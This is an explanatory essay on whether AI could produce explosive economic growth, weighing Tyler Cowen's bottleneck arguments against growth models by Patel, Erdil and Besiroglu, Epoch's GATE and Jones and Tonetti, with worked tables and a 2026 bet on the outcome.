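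In *Hive Mind*, subtitled *How Your Nation's IQ Matters So Much More Than Your Own*, the economist Garett Jones makes a broader claim about the benefits of intelligence to others. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, since richer countries have better schools and health care, and both can raise test scores. But Cowen infers the productivity of the whole system from wages, which assumes that the benefits to others are small, and he gives no evidence that they are.

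### Patel's questions about scale

Patel also repeatedly asked Cowen to imagine more people. One question drew on *The Extreme Shortage of High IQ Workers* (2023), a Marginal Revolution post by Cowen's co-author on the blog, Alex Tabarrok. The American labor force of 164 million contains about 164,000 people with a one-in-a-thousand IQ. Some would rather study philosophy, some are lazy and others never get the chance, so Tabarrok guessed that the country might place 100,000 in jobs that need them. Chip factories compete with mathematics, business and the military for these people, which helps explain why the United States relies on Taiwan for chips and on a single Dutch firm, ASML, for the machines that make them.

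Patel asked what would happen if there were a thousand times as many such people. That would be 164 million, as many as the whole labor force today. Cowen replied that he disagreed with the post and gave the argument about wages and bundles. This does not fully answer Tabarrok's point, because a chip industry can be severely short of people with rare talent even if ten extra IQ points do little for the average salary. But Tabarrok counted only IQ and did not estimate how more of it would affect growth.

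Cowen also holds that innovation depends more on the quality of a society's best people and institutions than on population size, and he cites Florence as an example. So many things went right there "at the top level", he said, that its art is still valuable today. Florence shows that a small population can achieve extraordinary things, but he picked it because it succeeded, and many towns of the same size left nothing comparable. A test of whether numbers matter would compare large and small populations with equally good institutions. If talent is spread evenly, a population a thousand times larger has about a thousand people as gifted as Florence's single best artist. Cowen can reply that most of them would never find a workshop or patron like those in Florence, but that is an argument that good institutions are scarce, not that talent has little value.

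Patel and Cowen were speaking at a conference of the progress studies movement, and Patel thought this view contradicted the movement's belief that better rules and research agencies could raise growth quickly. He asked how reform of the National Institutes of Health could matter so much when ten billion extra people, the smartest and most conscientious, would make hardly any difference. Cowen's position is consistent, because if institutions are the binding constraint, improving them should raise output far more than adding talent does. But he has to assume that the ten billion newcomers would not improve the institutions.

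Patel then asked what experts would say if the world's population and labor force were going to double tomorrow. Cowen answered that energy use would probably double over time, but he was not sure that growth would change noticeably. (The published transcript prints part of this answer under Patel's name, though it makes sense only as Cowen's.) Patel next asked whether a world with a tenth of the people could have today's economy and technology. Cowen said no, because "shrinking can kill you". He explained that companies that shrink too much often collapse, but companies that grow do not gain in proportion.

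This asymmetry is plausible for a sudden fall in population. A half-empty city still has to maintain all its pipes, and a firm that loses half its customers still owes all its debts. But Patel's question also covers a world that had always been small and never collapsed. If that world would be poorer per person and less advanced, the growth from one billion people to eight billion must have helped.

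Ordinary diminishing returns offer Cowen a better defense. With the elasticity of 0.5 from the earlier example, cutting intelligence to a tenth reduces output from 1 to 0.18, a factor of 5.5, while a tenfold increase raises it only to 1.82. A large loss of intelligence can therefore change output far more than a proportionally equal gain, even if shrinking has no special effect of its own. Cowen and Patel disagree about whether today's economy is at that point on the curve. Tabarrok's example of chip factories suggests that in some industries even the United States is still too small.

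### China and the Industrial Revolution

Patel's historical cases concern how fast the other inputs can grow. Cowen answers that China was catching up from an income of only about $200 per person, and the arithmetic supports him. Thirty years of 10% growth multiply that income by 17, to about $3,500, still far below the American level.

Patel replied, in effect, that people in a much richer future will regard today's rich countries as poor too. If AI produced useful designs much faster than the economy could build them, even the United States might be in a position like China's, with a large stock of untapped knowledge to catch up with. In China, power stations, roads, factories and a trained workforce all expanded together, but this does not show whether American voters and regulators would permit construction at a similar pace.

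Patel also imagined telling a farmer in 2000 BC that growth would one day be 10 or 100 times faster. The farmer could have listed bottlenecks too, and would have been wrong about the eventual result. Cowen said that he and the farmer would agree it would take a long time. Growth has accelerated enormously before, which supports Patel's point that bottlenecks do not fix its rate forever, but that acceleration took thousands of years, as Cowen's reply suggests.

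### Researchers and the growth of ideas

Growth economists have reason to expect population to matter, because any number of factories can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a machine. A larger population contains more potential discoverers, and everyone can benefit from what each one discovers. In Paul Romer's original 1990 model, doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the past half century, in which the number of researchers has risen many times over and the growth rate has not.

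Charles Jones changed the model so that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. One version is

growth rate of A = θ × R / A³

where A is productivity, which depends on the stock of ideas, R is the number of researchers and θ (theta) is a constant. The division by A³ means that each further 1% of productivity takes more research than the last. For growth to stay steady, R must rise as fast as A³, so productivity grows at one third of the rate at which the number of researchers grows. If that number rises 4% a year, productivity grows 1.3% a year. The exponent of 3 is an assumption, and a larger one would make extra researchers less valuable.

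Computer chips are the best-known example. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculate that keeping up the regular doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They find that research effort is rising and research productivity is falling in every industry, product and group of firms they examine.

Cowen can take this as support, because an 18-fold increase in talent has not sped up progress. In Jones's model, though, progress would have slowed without the additional people. Likewise, scientists in Korea, China and India may have kept growth near 2% when it would otherwise have fallen, so steady growth alone does not refute the model. It does not confirm the model either. If the arrival of these countries made the world's research workforce grow *faster* than before, growth should have picked up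 after some delay, and Cowen can fairly ask why it did not.

Cowen and Jones also describe different mechanisms. In Cowen's account, extra intelligence loses value because energy, approvals and institutions are scarce, so reform could in principle restore that value. Jones's explanation is that the easy discoveries are gone, which no reform can change, although more researchers always produce more ideas.

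The model also gives a way to work out answers to Patel's questions. Suppose the number of researchers has been rising 4% a year, then jumps once and afterward continues to rise at 4%:

| One-time jump in researchers | Average productivity growth over the next 10 years | Eventual productivity, compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% a year | 1 |
| Twofold | 2.3% a year | 1.26 |
| Tenfold | 6.1% a year | 2.15 |
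| Thousandfold | 23% a year | 10 |

A single doubling of the world's research workforce adds one percentage point to growth for a decade, and then the effect fades. Productivity eventually ends up about 26% higher, because the cube root of 2 is 1.26. After 40 years the gain is 22%, the same as from Cowen's extra half point a year. In this model, his forecast is equivalent to AI causing one such doubling. Even a tenfold increase produces growth well below the 20% Patel asked about, though he told Cowen that such an increase would produce an explosion.

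A thousandfold jump does produce one, with productivity more than tripling in the first year. But no laboratory could build the equipment or run the experiments that quickly, and no economy could put the results to use that fast. The formula includes only researchers and ideas, so it cannot account for any of the shortages Cowen has in mind, which gives his complaint about a "one-factor model" some force.

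Sustaining fast growth takes more than a one-time jump in the number of researchers. Productivity would grow about 8% a year if the number of researchers rose 25% a year, doubling roughly every three years. No human population could keep that up for long, because people take about two decades to raise and train, but AI systems might if they help to produce more AI systems.

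## What changes if machine workers can be copied

In the 2024 interview, Patel summed up the case for explosive growth by saying that AIs can make more AIs. A company with a capable AI system needs only more computers to run a second copy. In Patel's view, this removes the limit on labor that has held back every economy so far.

### Copying workers and whole firms

Patel (2025) developed the idea with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI in *What fully automated firms will look like*. The essay argues that most people who imagine human-level AI picture a very clever assistant for everyone and overlook the effects of copying. Google has a few engineers as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer but cannot hire a million more. If an AI had their skill and judgment, Google could run a million copies, each costing only the computing power it used. A firm could also copy a whole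 team that works well together, or replace Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of its chief executive.

Copying machine workers would answer Cowen's point that successful people have a rare combination of traits. The combination would have to be produced only once, because every copy would have all of the traits.

Copying might also speed up the replacement of slow institutions. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that outstanding companies don't clone themselves and take over every market because they are made of people, who cannot be copied. An automated company could open a thousand identical branches, so such rivals might replace today's universities, hospitals and agencies sooner than the 30 years Cowen guessed. But licenses, subsidies or laws protect many of those institutions, and copying would not remove that protection.

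Patel was 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work, and the essay assumes AI that can do almost anything a person can. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025) recommended it as "important throughout". In the essay, computing power replaces talent as the limit on what a firm can do. Patel also expects intellectual property and industry data, such as Tesla's millions of hours of recorded driving, to become more valuable, as Cowen's argument predicts for inputs that stay scarce.

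### Ricardo, Malthus and the trouble with categories

Cowen replied that Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, economists of the early 19th century, had already worked through this case with people in place of AI. In their account, when food was plentiful, families had more children and the workforce grew. Because the amount of land stayed the same, each extra worker added less to the harvest than the one before, and wages sank back toward subsistence. Cowen's argument applies the same reasoning to AI systems, which add less and less to output as their number grows if energy or building permits are limited as land was.

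Cowen conceded that Malthus and Ricardo were "too pessimistic". Patel pointed out that the world now has more than seven billion people and, as a result, many more ideas and industries. New ideas raised the yield of each hectare faster than population growth lowered the yield per worker, which neither Malthus nor Ricardo had expected.

The same history can support a forecast of explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, note that in a Malthusian world better technology feeds more people, who find more ideas, so growth should accelerate. It arguably did over recorded history, though the historical data are poor. That loop broke when population growth slowed in richer countries. AI could restore it, since a richer economy can always buy more computers.

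Cowen also doubts that economists know what kind of input AI is. In his 2025 post, he writes that AI is partly an increase in labor, partly an increase in capital and partly an increase in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output growth that more labor and capital do not explain. None of the three defines it well. He compares AI to "some Star Trek technology" that has landed in the backyard, and says the real question is how long people will need to fit it into everything else they do. This is a fair warning against precise forecasts, but if the standard models can't be trusted with AI, they can't support a forecast of half a percentage point either.

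### How a fixed input slows growth

Economists who model explosive growth answer that an input's category matters less than whether investment can increase its supply. A country can use part of this year's output to build more machines, but it can't increase human labor this way, at least in the short run. If AI can do the work of people, investment can increase the supply of labor too.

Suppose machines, including AI workers, are the only input. Each unit of machines produces one unit of output a year, people invest 30% of output in new machines, and 5% of machines wear out. The stock of machines then grows by

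0.30 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.25

or 25% a year, and so does output. Growth never slows, because a thousand times as many machines produce a thousand times as much. The rate depends heavily on the assumed productivity of machines. If each unit produced only 0.4 units of output a year, growth would be 7%.

If production also needs an input that nobody can increase, such as land, and that input earns 10% of income, output becomes K⁰·⁹, where K is the number of machines. Output and K both start at 1. Each machine produces less as machines multiply, because they share the same land. After K has risen a thousandfold, output per machine has halved, the stock of machines grows by only 10% a year, and output grows by 9%. If the fixed input's share is 40%, growth stops long before K has risen a thousandfold.

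| Income share of the fixed input | Growth of machines at the start | After a tenfold rise in machines | After a thousandfold rise | Growth stops when machines have multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | never stops |
| 10% | 25% | 19% | 10% | 60 million |
| 40% | 25% | 7% | not reached | 88 |
| 60% | 25% | 3% | not reached | 20 |

The last row is close to today's economy, in which human labor receives about 60% of income. It shows why building ordinary machines cannot keep growth high for long, and why sustained high growth depends so much on whether AI can do the work that earns that 60%. Yet even with a 40% share, output grows to about 2.6 times its starting level in the first ten years, an average of 10% a year, far above Cowen's forecast.

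The example assumes that machines can partly replace the fixed input, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity were 0.5, the ceiling rule given earlier would limit output to 10 times its starting level when the fixed share is 10%, and to 2.5 times when it is 40%. The example also omits new ideas, which could raise output by letting people produce more from the same land.

Growth on this scale would need such ideas. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* quotes the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the world does not have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times today's output. The economy would reach that size in about a century if it grew 3.5% a year, but in 13 years if it grew 30% a year. At the faster rate, people would have little more than a decade to find substitutes for those resources and build the industries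 to supply them.

### Three arguments for explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu begin with new ideas. If AI can do both production and research, more output pays for more machines and more research, and each raises output again. This process can continue even if ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's model. Using estimates of how fast research productivity has fallen, they calculate that growth keeps accelerating if accumulable inputs have more than 68% of output, which leaves less than 32% for fixed inputs. Once ideas are included, the table's fixed share of 10% would therefore allow explosive growth, but a share of 40% would not.

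Their second argument needs no new ideas at all. In a model with only labor and capital, where investment can increase both, growth passes 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of the computers and electricity for one AI worker and s is the share of output that people save and invest. They put c at about $15,000, using an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs and the price of hardware at the time. The required saving rate is then 20%, which is normal for a Western country. If an AI worker cost $50,000, people would have to save 46%. The calculation assumes that software can match the brain's efficiency, and because the model has no fixed input it corresponds to the first row of the table.

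The third argument is that if firms automate a large share of work within a few years, output jumps to a higher level, and growth is explosive during the jump even if it fades afterward.

Erdil and Besiroglu then examine nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce inputs and a preference for goods made by people. They find that many of these lack numbers. In their view, anyone who claims that land or energy will hold back growth should be able to say at what level, and they have not seen a convincing estimate. Cowen's argument is open to this criticism because he names bottlenecks without measuring them. But a missing estimate does not show that the limit is far away, and Erdil and Besiroglu list land, energy and capital among their own reasons for doubt.

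They argue that regulation could prevent explosive growth but would probably need lasting global cooperation, because any country that held back would give up enormous gains. The opposition Cowen describes is more local. A town can refuse a power line without a treaty, but this would stop growth everywhere only if most other towns did the same. The two researchers also accept that some economists consider institutions more fundamental to growth than the size of the workforce, which should lower confidence in their first argument. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

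All these results apply models built for ordinary growth to conditions nobody has observed. One of the main objections in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, is that the further a model is taken from its original setting, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter. Besiroglu replied that accelerations on this scale have happened before, with farming and then with industry.

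### How much work machines must take over

Full automation would remove human labor as a bottleneck. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for output to keep growing, from supplementary work, which the economy can grow without. If computing systems can do all the bottleneck work, growth no longer depends on the number of people. Much of the disagreement among modelers is about the period before then, when machines do only part of the work.

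Epoch AI's GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) models this transition. In the model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI perform more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them. They had expected bottlenecks between tasks to slow growth much more.

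The 30% result is less surprising if automation continues. GATE's default setting implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 between tasks. At that value, even unlimited output in 30% of labor tasks would raise total output to only about 2.5 times its starting level, assuming people move to the remaining tasks. An economy growing 20% a year would reach that ceiling in five years. Growth stays high in the model only because more tasks keep being automated, so the result depends on the pace of automation as much as on the share already automated.

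That pace comes from enormous investment. The model's best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and 50 times the $500 billion announced for OpenAI's Stargate project. The default run also has world growth at 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They tried to make the model more realistic by adding uncertainty for investors, a gap between what AI research is worth to society and what developers earn from it, and a rule that workers who lose their tasks cannot move to other tasks. With all three changes, growth is still 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks.

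Those additions do not cover Cowen's main concerns. GATE does not model the slow diffusion of technology or separately account for the robots that physical work would need. It also omits growth in total factor productivity, and including it would raise the forecasts further. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model, asked for a clearer economic justification of some of its parts, especially the choice between using computing power to train AI and using it to run AI. GATE is good evidence that scarce human labor alone need not keep growth near 2.5%, but it provides no evidence about how permits, hospitals or voters might limit growth.

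Jones and Tonetti reach much lower figures by starting from the historical record. In their account, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve at least 3 percentage points a year faster. They estimate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, TFP growth in American private business up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic".

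They then simulate two futures. In the March 2026 draft, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. Real income cannot be infinite, so the model breaks down at that date. In both cases, automation leads to ideas and ideas lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper in November 2026, and its subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, states the main conclusion.

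The first simulation reaches Cowen's number only in half a century, so on its own it makes his forecast look too high for the next few decades. Other estimates for the coming decade are both above and below his. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who calculate 0.7.

### Whether past automation is a good guide

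Coey accepts the paper as a measurement of the past but doubts that its parameters will hold once AI arrives. If AI helps scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, research will become more productive than past data imply. The model also has a single stock of ideas, so it cannot represent AI research speeding up further AI research in particular. And it treats people and machines as substitutes within each task, when in practice a better machine often makes the person using it more productive, which could ease a bottleneck before anyone automates it.

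Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input that investment can increase. This may change less than it seems to, because machines in the model are already such an input and can fully replace people in any task they do well enough. Adding digital workers would speed up growth only if they became good at the remaining tasks sooner than the model's machines do, so the disagreement is again about the pace of automation.

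A general-purpose robot would be the clearest case of faster automation. Past machines mostly took over one kind of task at a time, leaving people with many varied tasks, such as rewiring old buildings or caring for patients with dementia. A robot that could learn any physical job would quickly reduce the number of tasks left to people. The low elasticity between tasks would then matter much less, because the tasks limiting output would no longer depend on human labor. Energy, materials and permission could still be scarce. Two people using the same equations could therefore forecast very different growth for the 2030s if one expects such robots by 2030 and the other expects them in the 2050s.

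*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) develops the Anthropic scenarios mentioned earlier. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The scenarios are illustrations and not forecasts, but they show that an economist who takes weak links seriously, as Charles Jones does, can still get double-digit growth from fast enough automation.

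### The conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth below 10%. A slightly extended textbook model produces an explosion once machines replace labor. Their objection is that such models need five conditions to hold together:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce, and not on goods that still need human contact, messy work or scarce materials.
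3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

If the five conditions were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. But they are not independent, since AI that could automate the whole economy could probably automate research too. The fifth is not always necessary, because Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument produces 30% growth without technological progress, though it requires cheap AI workers and no fixed inputs. The first two conditions are the most demanding, and they are close to Cowen's bottlenecks and to cost disease.

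Moll and Imas also hold that AI differs from adding a million new workers to the economy, which bears on Patel's request that Cowen forget about AI and imagine the labor force doubling. Two of the conditions suggest why that comparison could mislead. New workers spend their wages, so they add demand as well as labor, while the income from an AI system goes to its owners, who may spend less of it. People can also do the physical and awkward parts of a job from the first day. On the other hand, AI workers need no houses or schools, and if their owners invest the income in more machines, that spending is demand too.

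Moll has bet $40,000 on his view, and Andrew Ho has joined him with $200,000, under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed on 15–16 August. Against them, the philosopher William MacAskill put up $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen $25,000 each. MacAskill's side wins if real American GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. Growth is measured from the previous peak so that a recovery from a recession does not count. Anthropic's extreme scenario, with total growth of 15.4%, would come very close to the 15% threshold after allowing for population growth.

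The odds are 4 to 1, so the bet breaks even if explosive growth by 2033 has a 20% probability. MacAskill's side can think such growth is unlikely and still find the bet worthwhile. They might even want better odds than their beliefs alone would require, because the stakes are adjusted for inflation but not for income growth, and $40,000 would matter less in a much richer country. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sided with Moll. The bet cannot test Moll's baseline of 4% to 5% against Cowen's 2.5%, because Moll and Ho win in either case.
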